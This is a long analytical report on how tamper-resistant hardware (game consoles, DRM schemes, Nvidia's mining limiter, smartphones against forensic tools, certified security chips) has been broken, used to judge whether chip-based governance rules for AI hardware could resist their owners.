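The Xbox, released in November 2001, started from 512 bytes of secret code inside one of its chips. This code used a secret key, the same in every Xbox, to decrypt the next program from ordinary flash memory. Huang (2002), in the MIT memo *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, describes how he got the key without opening the chip, which would have required an electron microscope. The secret code travelled unencrypted from that chip to the main processor, and Microsoft had relied on the connection being too fast to monitor. Commercial monitoring equipment cost over $25,000, but Huang, then a graduate student, built his own in three weeks of spare time for about $50 per board.

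Anyone with the key could run their own code on any Xbox, because after decrypting the next program, the console checked only that a fixed number appeared near the end. Huang recommended using public-key signatures instead, so that the only secret would be Microsoft's private key, which the console does not need. He warned that if a maker ships secrets in hardware, "the users will eventually–and perhaps quickly–know your secrets".

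Another hacker had meanwhile found an attack that needed no key. Before decrypting anything, the secret code read some hardware settings from the flash memory without checking them, and altered settings could make it skip the decryption. Microsoft could not change the code in consoles it had already sold. It revised later consoles, but hackers defeated the revision too. In the talk *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Steil (2005), a member of the Xbox Linux Project, asked the audience to look at the design from Microsoft's point of view.

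### The PlayStation 3 signing error

Sony's PlayStation 3 went four years without being hacked, from November 2006 to December 2010. *Console Hacking 2010* (Bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) compared it with other locked devices, most of which were hacked within a year, including the iPhone in 11 days and the iPad in one. The group suggested that the PS3 lasted longer because Sony had let owners install Linux, so the people who usually broke consoles to run their own software had little need to. Sony left the feature out of a slimmer model in 2009 and removed it from older consoles in 2010. By the group's count, the PS3 was hacked 12 months after Sony began closing it to Linux.

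The group first exploited a bug to extract keys that decrypt the console's system software. They then examined Sony's signatures, which used ECDSA, the scheme that TEE.fail and TPM-FAIL attacked. Each signature needs a fresh secret number k, but Sony had used the same k repeatedly. That also made r the same, so two signatures gave two equations with only two unknowns, k and the private key d:

s₁ = (h₁ + r × d) ÷ k

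s₂ = (h₂ + r × d) ÷ k

Subtracting one from the other removes d:

k = (h₂ − h₁) ÷ (s₂ − s₁)

For example, in ordinary arithmetic with small numbers, suppose r is 5, the two messages have hashes of 1 and 10, and their signatures have s values of 12 and 15. Then k = (10 − 1) ÷ (15 − 12) = 3, and d = (12 × 3 − 1) ÷ 5 = 7.

Anyone with the private key could sign programs that a PS3 would accept as Sony's. The key had never been inside a console, so better tamper resistance would not have protected it from this mistake. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reports that the hacker George Hotz published the console's root key four days after the talk.

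Sony could repair only part of the damage. It switched to new keys in a January 2011 update, but bushing and colleagues had listed two early boot stages that Sony could neither update nor revoke. In October 2012 hackers published keys from one of those stages, which let them decrypt later updates. Only newly manufactured consoles had corrected boot code.

### The Xbox 360 and the Nintendo Switch

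Microsoft gave the Xbox 360 encrypted memory, fuses that blocked old software, and a hypervisor (a small program that supervises the operating system). Within about a year of the console's release in 2005, owners could play copied games by altering the disc drive's firmware, but this did not let them run their own programs. An early flaw in the hypervisor let them do so until Microsoft fixed it with an update.

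In August 2011 the hackers GliGli and Tiros published the reset glitch, a fault injection attack on the Xbox 360. They slowed the processor and sent it a very short reset signal while it was comparing a program's hash with the correct value. The signal was too short to restart the processor but could make the comparison report a match. About one attempt in four worked, and a small added circuit board repeated the attack until one did. Microsoft's updates could not reliably stop it in existing consoles, although later models resisted it. In *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*, Rob (2026) describes a break released in October 2026 that needs no added circuit board and persists after a restart.

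The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017 with an Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1. In April 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched group published Fusée Gelée, a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. The chip's recovery mode accepted commands over a USB cable but did not properly check the length of one kind of request. An attacker could therefore make the chip overwrite its own working memory and run the attacker's code before checking any signature. Starting the attack required only a cable and a way to bridge two contacts on the console.

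Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switches by then. Temkin had warned Nvidia and Nintendo before publishing, but Nvidia could correct the boot ROM only in new chips. Other products with the same family of chips had the flaw too. Fusée Gelée shows that Nvidia has shipped a simple mistake in code it could not repair. It doesn't show that Nvidia's AI GPUs are vulnerable, because they use different boot code.

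None of these four breaks required anyone to probe or edit a chip's circuits. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) similarly found that the modchips owners solder into consoles worked because of implementation errors and poor security architecture. Much of the research that cites modchips instead proposes ways to detect physical changes to the board.

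### Why the Xbox One lasted 12 years

The Xbox One, released in November 2013, is the best evidence that a maker can secure a device against its owners. Chen (2019) said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about Microsoft's design, that nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating in nearly six years.

Microsoft assumed from the start that the owner was the attacker. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the designers trusted only the main processor chip and assumed the owner could monitor or replace everything connected to it, including the memory and disk. A security processor controlled start-up and made each key available only at the stage that needed it. An owner who copied Huang's method would have found only encrypted data.

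Microsoft also limited the damage from a successful attack. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that eventually announced a break, explains that each layer of software was tied to changing keys, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. The boot ROM was the only critical code Microsoft could not replace, so it kept that code very small and added random delays and repeated checks to resist glitches.

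3mdeb reports that Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to stop every attacker. According to the same summary, Chen described a group that bought several consoles, removed a chip's layers one at a time and defeated the protections with sophisticated tools. If that is accurate, the Xbox One's record was only that no one had broken it cheaply or publicly.

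Hobbyists also had less reason to attack Microsoft's console, because the company offered an official developer mode in which owners could run their own programs and released many of its games for PCs as well. Nobody can separate the effect of this weaker motive from that of the hardware, but the PS3's history suggests that it mattered.

Markus Gaasedelen finally broke the original Xbox One's boot ROM and presented the attack, called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in 2026. He briefly lowered the voltage because the trick that had worked on the Xbox 360 was not possible, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). The attack needs two of these voltage glitches in one start-up. The first makes the security processor skip the step that protects its memory, and the second makes it jump to the attacker's code. Each works about 1% of the time, according to Semiconductor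 Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, so both work together in about 1 in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing took millions of test runs.

The attacker then controls everything that starts afterwards and can decrypt all the firmware. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* points out that the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for most owners. But the low odds of success would be less of an obstacle to someone with an expensive chip and a machine to repeat the attempts. If each attempt took one second, 10,000 attempts would take just under three hours.

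| Console | On sale | Break | Time on sale before the break | Method | Could the maker repair sold consoles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | 6 months | Reading a shared key from an unencrypted connection | No |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | August 2011 | Nearly 6 years (piracy within about 1 year) | Reset glitch during a signature check | No |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4 years | Calculating Sony's key from faulty signatures | Partly |
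| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Software flaw in the boot ROM | No |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years | Two voltage glitches during start-up | No |

### Current consoles

Hackers have broken the protections on Sony's and Nintendo's current consoles by exploiting software flaws that updates can fix. In September 2026 hackers released a PlayStation 5 jailbreak, a way to run unapproved software, that worked on many versions of the console's system software. Barr (2026) reports in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* that Sony issued a corrected version and required it for online play. By October 19 a hacker had posted a video that seemed to show a jailbreak of the corrected version, and two days later Sony released another update. A programme that pays people to report flaws had not kept the flaws secret. Parreno (2026) describes in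 *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* a hacker who reported two flaws, learned that there would be no payment because someone else had already reported them, and announced that an exploit would soon be public.

Nintendo's Switch 2 lasted 16 months before it was jailbroken. Hajhamid (2026), in *jailbreaking the switch 2*, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find flaws and test attacks, and connected a Bluetooth light-switch presser so that Codex could restart the console when it crashed. The jailbreak took Hajhamid and the agent about two weeks of substantial work. Hackers had long ago used a flaw in the original Switch to break its root of trust, so Hajhamid could decrypt and study software that also runs on the Switch 2. Nintendo apparently fixed the Switch 2 flaw within about three weeks, according to Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only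 Exploit*.

### Two ways to protect a film

Digital rights management (DRM) restricts what people can do with films, music and other copyrighted material they have bought. Two DRM systems from the 2000s show that security depends heavily on which keys the devices share.

HDCP, which Intel developed, encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Any two approved devices have to agree on a key without having met before. Intel's solution was a secret master table from which it calculated every device's keys. A table with two rows is enough to show the principle:

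| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 2 |

The player has the public number 1 and receives row 1 (3 and 5) as its secret keys. The screen has the public number 2 and receives row 2 (5 and 2). They exchange public numbers, and each looks up the other's number in its own row. Both find 5, which becomes their shared key. But anyone who extracts the keys from both devices has the whole table. The real table had 40 rows, and each device's keys were sums of several rows. Scott Crosby, Ian Goldberg and colleagues warned in 2001 that the keys of about 40 devices would be enough to calculate the whole table.

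In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the master table online, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. Nobody has publicly established whether it came from opened devices or from an insider. HDCP could block individual devices whose keys leaked, but the leaked table made this useless because anyone could now calculate keys for a new device. The following year researchers at Ruhr University Bochum intercepted protected video with a board costing about €200. Later versions of HDCP use a different method, but the makers of existing devices could not make the old one secure again.

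AACS, the system on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, lets its operators exclude one player while the rest keep working. Suppose there are eight players. Each holds its own key, a key it shares with one neighbour, a key for its group of four and a key for all eight. A disc normally carries the film's key encrypted once, with the key for all eight. To exclude player 3, the publisher puts three encrypted copies of the film's key on new discs, using the key for players 5 to 8, the key for players 1 and 2, and player 4's own key. Player 3 has none of those keys. AACS uses a more compact version of this scheme for billions of possible players.

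Hackers began extracting AACS keys in late 2006 from programs that played discs on ordinary PCs, where the keys passed through memory that the owner could read. The licensing body replaced the exposed keys in April 2007, and the player companies issued updates. In May, hackers had a new key about a week before the first discs that used it went on sale. The exclusion system worked as designed, but it could not protect discs already sold or stop hackers from attacking the next version of the same software. It also worked only against players whose keys the licensing body knew had leaked.

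### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict what buyers do with its GPUs. Graphics cards were scarce in early 2021, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency they could earn by doing large amounts of computation. Nvidia announced in February that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games ran normally. It also introduced a separate range of cards for miners.

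The card recognised mining by the distinctive way it used the GPU. Nvidia said that owners could not remove the limit by altering the driver alone (the program that lets the operating system use the card), because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another in a secure handshake.

In March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally included internal development code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners had already copied it, and the cards accepted it as genuine because Nvidia had signed it. In May Nvidia began shipping revised cards that needed newer drivers, and it extended the limit to several more powerful models under the label "Lite Hash Rate".

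A version of the mining program NBMiner released in August 2021 reached about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. A card capable of 100 million calculations a second, which Nvidia had held to about 50 million, could now do about 70 million. The program adjusted its work to avoid setting off the limiter. Other programs stayed under the limit for Ethereum and used the card's remaining capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency.

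The limit also became a reason to attack Nvidia. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole a large amount of company data and demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter from its firmware. The group leaked two certificates for signing Windows drivers, which criminals then used to make malware look like Nvidia software. The certificates were not the keys that sign GPU firmware, but the theft shows why a government would have to worry about the manufacturer's security.

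In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the limited cards, and NBMiner followed within days. NiceHash does not appear to have published its method, and there is no public evidence that it broke the GPU's secure boot. The limit had lasted about 15 months but was only partly effective for the last nine. The limit mattered little after September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

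This is a poor precedent for any rule that requires a chip to recognise a forbidden kind of work, such as training a large AI model, because an owner can disguise the work. A location check avoids this problem, as does a licence that stops the chip whatever it is doing, but both would still depend on Nvidia never signing a driver or firmware release that switched them off by mistake.

### How far do these cases apply to AI chips?

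Hobbyists who break consoles are numerous and anonymous, and they usually publish what they find. A few companies own most AI chips, and they have offices that a regulator can visit. A fine or the loss of future chip supplies might deter these companies, though smugglers have less to lose.

When hackers publish console breaks, the makers' security record looks worse, but the makers also learn what to fix. Nintendo could fix the Switch 2 because Hajhamid described the jailbreak on a public blog. A company that defeated a licence check on its own GPUs would have strong reason to keep it secret, so the regulator might never learn that a fix was needed. A long period without a public break would therefore be weaker evidence of security for an AI chip than it was for the Xbox One.

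AI chip owners can also spend far more than console owners. Microsoft's $600 target made sense when attackers stood to gain free games. A company with 10,000 GPUs could spend $1 million developing an attack, or only $100 per GPU, if the attack then worked cheaply on all of them. It could also afford to ruin some chips while practising, which few console owners would do.

The makers' motives differ too. Microsoft and Sony lose money when their protections fail, so Microsoft paid for a custom security processor and Sony released two PlayStation updates within days. Nvidia also had a commercial reason for its mining limit, which was to keep cards available for gamers and sell miners a separate product. A governance function might instead reduce Nvidia's sales, since some buyers would prefer a chip without one. If the law required the function but set no standard for how well it must resist the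 chip's owner, Nvidia would have little reason to spend as much on protecting it as Microsoft spent on the Xbox One.

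## How well do smartphones withstand police and forensic firms?

The maker and the owner of a locked smartphone both want to keep attackers out. The attacker is often a police force that has seized the phone and can buy tools from forensic firms. The best-known firms are Cellebrite, an Israeli company, and Magnet Forensics, which sells a tool called Graykey. Both firms keep the exact list of phones they can open secret, but their customer documents have leaked several times since 2024.

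### How a passcode becomes a key

An iPhone encrypts its owner's files with keys that depend on the passcode and on a random number fused into the main chip. A small processor on that chip, the Secure Enclave, combines the two. Unlike Intel's and AMD's enclaves, it does not share a processor core with other software. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that software can have data encrypted with the fused number but cannot read the number. Since 2015 the enclave has generated this number during manufacture, so Apple has no copy to hand over.

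Every guess at the passcode therefore has to go through the phone. If police could copy everything they needed onto their own computers, they could guess a six-digit code almost immediately. The phone's calculation is deliberately slow, at about 80 milliseconds per guess according to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*. Trying every possible code at that speed would take:

six digits: 10⁶ × 0.08 seconds = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

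six lowercase letters or digits: 36⁶ × 0.08 seconds ≈ 5.5 years

A six-digit code needs further protection, so the enclave also imposes delays after wrong guesses. These rise from one minute after the fourth to eight hours after the ninth, and total 12 hours and 21 minutes. A tenth wrong guess locks the phone, or erases it if the owner has chosen that setting. Someone with ten guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

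A phone has to protect its count of wrong passcode guesses from tampering. PC owners, for example, can defeat some TPM counters by blocking commands or restoring old records. Since the iPhone 12 (2020), iPhones have kept the count in a second security chip, which also holds a random value that the enclave needs to decrypt the owner's files. The chip raises the count before it checks a guess, so an attacker can't avoid the count by cutting the power after a wrong guess. Blocking messages to the chip also fails, because the attacker then never receives the random value. The chip erases that value if the guesses run out.

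Google's Pixel phones have a similar security chip, the Titan M, but most cheaper Android phones rely on a protected area of the main processor. *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026), by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, describes how the security company Quarkslab defeated this protection on Samsung's A22. Quarkslab used a flaw in the boot ROM to replace the software that checked passcodes, then extracted enough data to guess the passcode on another computer, an attack that only a long password would have resisted.

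### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that one of them had used. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple's help. It wanted Apple to write and sign a special version of the phone's software that would accept passcode guesses from a computer, add no delays between them and never erase the data. The FBI could not do this itself because the phone accepted only software with Apple's signature. The 5C had no Secure Enclave, so its ordinary operating system enforced the limits on guessing. Without those limits, the FBI could have tried every four-digit code in 13 minutes.

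Apple refused, arguing that this would weaken security for all its users. In March the FBI announced that it had got into the phone with a contractor's help, and dropped the case. Schneier on Security's *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist’s iPhone* (2021) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation that identified the contractor as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. One of its researchers had found a flaw in Mozilla code that Apple used to connect accessories to the charging port. A colleague combined it with other flaws to take control of the phone and try passcodes without triggering the erasure.

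Azimuth practised on a dozen iPhone 5Cs, some bought on eBay, according to BGR's *The True Story Of How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's*. Mozilla fixed the flaw about a month after the FBI used it, without knowing that the FBI had done so.

FBI Director James Comey had hinted that the FBI paid more than $1.3 million for the method, but Fortune (2016) reported that government sources said the price was under $1 million. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said it was $900,000, according to Courthouse News. The FBI could use the method on other iPhone 5Cs running iOS 9 without paying again.

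### Which phones could police open?

How well a phone resists depends largely on whether anyone has unlocked it since it last started. The keys to most of the owner's data are not in memory until the first unlock. The phone then keeps many of them there so that apps can work while the screen is locked. An attacker who takes over the operating system at that point can read the files those keys protect without the passcode.

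Police and forensic firms usually break into a locked phone through its USB port. Osservatorio Nessuno estimates that a device plugged into a locked Android phone can reach about 200 drivers, the programs that handle accessories, and any of them may contain a flaw. Amnesty International (2025) analysed a Serbian student protester's phone that had been unlocked with a Cellebrite tool. The attack used flaws in USB drivers, including one in code from 2008.

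The leaked documents show how much the two states differ:

| Date of document | Tool | Phones | Not unlocked since start-up | Unlocked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Cellebrite | iPhones on iOS 17.4 or later | "In Research" | "In Research" |
| April 2024 | Cellebrite | Pixel 6, 7 and 8 | No access | Access |
| November 2024 | Graykey | Pixel 9 | No access | Partial data |
| February 2025 | Cellebrite | Most Android phones except Pixels and Samsungs | Access | Access |
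| February 2025 | Cellebrite | Pixels with Google's Android | Generally no passcode guessing | Full copy of files |
| February 2025 | Cellebrite | Pixels with GrapheneOS | No access | No access |
| October 2025 | Cellebrite | Pixel 6 to 9 with Google's Android | Some data, but no passcode guessing | More data |

404 Media's *Leaked Docs Show What Phones Cellebrite Can (and Can’t) Unlock* describes the April 2024 documents, which the outlet verified. Apple's results look impressive, but iOS 17.4 was only about a month old at the time. GrapheneOS, which makes a hardened version of Android for Pixels, complained in July that news sites were treating the April list as current when Cellebrite had already issued a newer one.

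The February 2025 entries come from Osservatorio Nessuno's *A deep dive into Cellebrite Android support as of February 2025* (2025). GrapheneOS runs on the same hardware as Google's Android, so its better result must come from software. GrapheneOS restricts the USB port more tightly and makes memory errors harder to exploit. The October 2025 document leaked after someone joined a Cellebrite video call. Android Authority repeats the leaker's claim that the hardware costs about $1,000, plus a licence.

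Cellebrite's documents also suggest that Apple's second security chip made iPhones harder to break into. Participants in the forum discussion *Claims made by forensics companies, their capabilities, and how GrapheneOS fares* interpret the documents as showing about 12 guesses a second on some older iPhones. That is almost as fast as the 80-millisecond calculation allows, so Cellebrite must have bypassed all the other delays. It could not do the same on the iPhone 12 or later. Graykey's results fit this pattern. MacRumors' *'Graykey' Tool Used by Law Enforcement Can Only Partially Unlock iOS 18* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Graykey could apparently open the iPhone 11 fully but got only "partial" data from most iPhones on iOS 18.

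The same forum discussion describes a Cellebrite feature that recovers an iPhone's passcode without guessing, but only for a limited time. One participant suspects that the phone does not properly clear the passcode from memory after the owner types it. If so, the security chip's limit on guesses would not help.

Forensic firms have gained some access to newer iPhones. In March 2026 Cellebrite (2026) announced support for the iPhone 17 and iOS 26, about six months after their release, though support can mean much less than recovering the passcode. In October a leaked document described a Cellebrite product called Advanced Unlocks, for iPhones that someone has unlocked since start-up. It uses a device with a range of about 8 metres and works even when the phone's stricter USB protections are on. Schneier (2026) suggests in *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day* that it may exploit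 an unknown flaw in the phone's radio.

A forensic firm cannot easily take back a tool it has sold. Russian authorities seized the activist Andrey Pivovarov's iPhone 12 on May 31, 2021, and opened it with Cellebrite's tools on June 17 (Paganini, 2026, *Activist Phone Hacked With Cellebrite After Russia Contract Cancellation*). Cellebrite had announced three months earlier that it was ending sales to Russia. Citizen Lab's investigation, *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*, uncovered this and found that the authorities apparently failed to open his MacBook.

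### Why checkm8 did not reveal passcodes

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple could not fix it in phones already sold, and MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) estimated that it affected hundreds of millions of devices. An attacker needs the phone in hand and has to put it in a special recovery mode, connect it to a computer, and repeat the attack after every restart.

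Checkm8 gives an attacker control of the main processor, but from the iPhone 5s onwards the Secure Enclave still handles the passcode, the fused number and the delays between guesses. CERT/CC notes that an attacker without the PIN or fingerprint cannot reach the data the enclave protects. Apple had also planned for a broken boot ROM. According to a 2016 Apple presentation cited in Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), switching a phone to a less secure state for debugging forced the enclave to change the key combined with the passcode, which made the owner's data permanently unreadable. From the iPhone 7 onwards, the enclave also blocks access to password-protected data if the phone starts in the recovery mode that checkm8 uses.

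An attacker therefore needs a second flaw, in the enclave itself. ITPro's *Apple's T2 security chip has an "unpatchable" vulnerability* describes how researchers combined checkm8 with one such flaw, blackbird, to take over the security chip in some Macs.

In June 2026 researchers at Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a boot ROM flaw in the next two generations of Apple's phone chips, the A12 and A13 (Mendes 2026, *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*). Every generation of iPhone chip from the A5 of 2011 to the A13 of 2019 now has a publicly known flaw that Apple cannot repair.

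### Restarting a phone before police can open it

A seized phone usually stops receiving updates, so police can store it until a forensic firm finds a flaw in its software. Apple counters this by restarting any iPhone that has stayed locked for 72 hours, which clears the keys from memory. Security researcher Jiska Classen (writing as naehrdine, 2024) found in *Reverse Engineering iOS 18 Inactivity Reboot* that the Secure Enclave keeps track of the time, so an attacker who controls only the main processor should be unable to reset the timer. Police noticed the feature in November 2024, when iPhones they had stored for examination began restarting, according to 404 Media's *Apple Quietly Introduced iPhone Reboot Code Which is Locking Out Cops*.

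Google later added a 72-hour restart to Android, and GrapheneOS restarts after 18 hours by default. In *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026), the Public Interest Technology Group writes that it suspects Google chose 72 hours as a compromise with the authorities. The group advises owners who expect a seizure to switch the phone off.

Apple also limits the USB port to charging once a phone has been locked for an hour. But Osservatorio Nessuno describes a bug that let an attacker turn data connections back on without unlocking the phone. Apple fixed it in 2025. *GrayKey maker can reportedly bypass the iPhone’s ‘Inactivity Reboot’ security feature* (Mendes, 2026) reported in October that Magnet Forensics had found a way to prevent the automatic restart. Police could then keep a phone running "for an infinite amount of time", a phrase quoted in TechRadar's *Report claims cops have breached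 one of iOS’s most secure features*, and wait for another flaw to be found.

### What a governance function would lack

Phones provide some of the best evidence that a small, well-funded security chip can resist determined attackers. No leaked document appears to show Cellebrite or Graykey guessing the passcode of an iPhone 12 or later, although police forces would pay well for that ability. This evidence covers commercial tools, not what intelligence agencies can do in their own chip laboratories. Security chips do have flaws, and Quarkslab once ran its own code on Google's Titan M. Google fixed that flaw and offers up to $1.5 million for the most serious attacks on the chip's successor.

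An AI chip could record used licences in a similar component, and that record would be much harder to roll back than one on an ordinary flash chip. But the phone's component also holds a value that the phone needs to decrypt the owner's files. A GPU needs no such secret to do calculations, so an owner who got it to run altered firmware could ignore the licence record.

The phone's owner also supplies a passcode, which is normally absent from a seized phone. If the passcode is long enough, the files stay safe even from an attacker who has read everything in the chip. An AI chip, by contrast, has to enforce its rule using only what is inside it and what the regulator sends. The regulator's private key stops an owner from forging a licence, but not from making the chip skip the licence check. A working AI chip also resembles a phone that someone has already unlocked, because its software is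 running and its keys are in use. Forensic firms have had most of their success with phones in that state.

Phone owners also help protect their phones by installing updates and switching them off when they expect trouble. An AI company trying to escape a rule would refuse updates and keep the chip in whatever state was easiest to attack. Police also cannot risk destroying the one phone that holds their evidence, whereas an AI company can risk destroying a chip because it has spares.

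Jailbreaking is a closer comparison, because the owner is attacking Apple's restrictions and already knows the passcode. In October 2026 the security company Calif.io demonstrated a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro that survives a restart, the first of its kind since iOS 9 in 2015, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). The 11-year gap suggests that Apple can resist owners as well as police. But jailbreaks that owners had to repeat after each restart appeared in the meantime, including ones based on checkm8. Repeating a jailbreak is inconvenient on a phone, but the owner of an AI server could leave it running for months.

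## Does security certification predict tamper resistance?

A regulator cannot easily find out how well a chip would resist tampering by its owner. Banks and governments have the same problem with smart cards and security modules, and mostly rely on certificates based on laboratory tests. The two main schemes are FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic devices and software, and Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products of any kind.

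### What the certificates measure

FIPS 140 has four levels, and the physical requirements rise with each:

- Level 1: ordinary production-quality parts, with no special physical protection.
- Level 2: tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage.
- Level 3: a strong enclosure, with circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4: an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once, plus protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

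These levels list the defences a device must have. They do not estimate what an attack would cost.

Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses most of what the laboratory will check. The vendor writes a "security target" that sets out what the product should do (*Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, 2019). A private laboratory, supervised by an official body, compares the product with that document and looks for weaknesses. Certification costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or years, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

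The best-known result is the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the product also met some stricter requirements. The EAL mostly reflects how carefully the vendor developed, documented and tested the product. A separate vulnerability rating, AVA_VAN, on a scale of 1 to 5, is a better guide to tamper resistance because it depends on how hard the laboratory thinks an attack would be.

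### ROCA, a flaw in the public keys

In January 2017 researchers discovered that they could calculate private keys made by certified chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. The keys were for RSA, an encryption and signature scheme in which a chip picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product. Anyone who can split the product into p and q can calculate the private key.

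Infineon's software library, probably to save time, built its primes from a formula:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M was a fixed product of small primes, and the chip chose only k and a at random. If M were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime could leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but a prime from this formula could leave only 12. The real M was much larger, so the loss of randomness was severe. Nemec, Sys and colleagues calculated in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that each 256-bit prime in a 512-bit key contained only 99 bits of randomness.

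They could recognise an affected key in microseconds, because the product of two such primes also leaves one of the few permitted remainders. To break the key, they guessed the remainder of p and calculated the rest of p with Coppersmith's method, which was already known. The full M left too many remainders to try, so they replaced it with a smaller number that divides it. *Public disclosure*, published by CRoCS, the Masaryk University research centre where part of the team worked, estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 and a 2048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000.

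The affected chips held FIPS 140-2 certificates and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. The flawed code dated from 2012 at the latest, so it had gone unnoticed for about five years. Nemec and colleagues had no access to the code and found the flaw by statistically analyzing keys they had exported from smart cards. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

The attacker needs only the public key, so no amount of tamper resistance would have helped. An AI chip's attestation certificate also contains a public key, so a similar flaw would let anyone with the certificate forge that chip's reports.

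### EUCLEAK, and what it would score

The attack in *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) required physical access, and it affected chips with some of the highest security ratings available. Roche, who works for NinjaLab, a French company that tests security chips, extracted a signing key from a YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to websites. Its Infineon chip was certified at EAL6+. The vulnerable cryptographic library had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years, at AVA_VAN 4 for TPMs and 5 for other chips.

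The weak point was again the secret number k in an ECDSA signature. The chip has to divide by k. In modular arithmetic, this means running Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions with remainders whose steps depend on k. With a modulus of 17, for example, the number 8 takes one division to reach a remainder of 1 (17 = 2 × 8 + 1), while 5 takes two (17 = 3 × 5 + 2, then 5 = 2 × 2 + 1). Infineon's chip disguised k by multiplying it by a random number. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic radiation, used the timing of the steps to recover the disguised value, and then found k by trying the possible multipliers, which were short enough to search.

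Roche practised on a smart card that had a similar Infineon chip and let him load keys he already knew. The project took two years, with long breaks. The finished attack requires a few minutes with the device, about €10,000 of equipment and roughly a day of calculation.

Evaluators score such an attack with a points system. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives points for developing the attack and for repeating it on another device, and adds them together. Applied to Roche's account, its tables give approximately this result:

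| Factor | Developing the attack | Points | Repeating the attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month | 5 | Just over a day | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient, with instructions | 2 |
| Confidential knowledge of the chip | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Number of devices | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 13 | | 10 |

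The total is 23. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists thresholds of 25 points for resistance to attackers of "moderate" potential, which AVA_VAN 4 requires, and 31 for "high", which AVA_VAN 5 requires. A chip open to this attack should therefore have failed at both levels. An evaluator could justify a few more points, for example by counting several kinds of expert or adding two for identifying the practice card, but even a generous count would come to about 30.

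The laboratories probably missed the flaw partly because their time was limited. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months and considers it unlikely that an evaluator would attack one for longer than three months. The 80 evaluations also covered successive versions of the same library, so they were far from independent. According to Roche, nobody had publicly shown a side-channel attack on this form of Euclid's algorithm before, and a 2020 paper had noted that experts considered it safe.

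The scoring system also rewards secrecy, as Nemec and colleagues complained. An attack gets nine extra points if it needs design details known to only a few people. If EUCLEAK had needed such details, it would have scored 32, and the same leak would not have ruled out the highest rating. Rival states would want an AI chip's design to be public, but a chip with a public design could not earn those points.

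### Other certified products that failed

ROCA and EUCLEAK were not isolated cases. Researchers have broken other certified chips by studying their signatures, including the STMicroelectronics TPM in TPM-FAIL. Janovsky and colleagues describe two more, Minerva and an attack on Google's Titan security key:

| Flaw | Product | Certificate | Time unnoticed | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon smart cards and TPMs | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL5+ | About 5 years | Masaryk University, Enigma Bridge and Ca' Foscari University |
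| Minerva (2019) | Athena IDProtect smart card | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria | About 7 years | Masaryk University |
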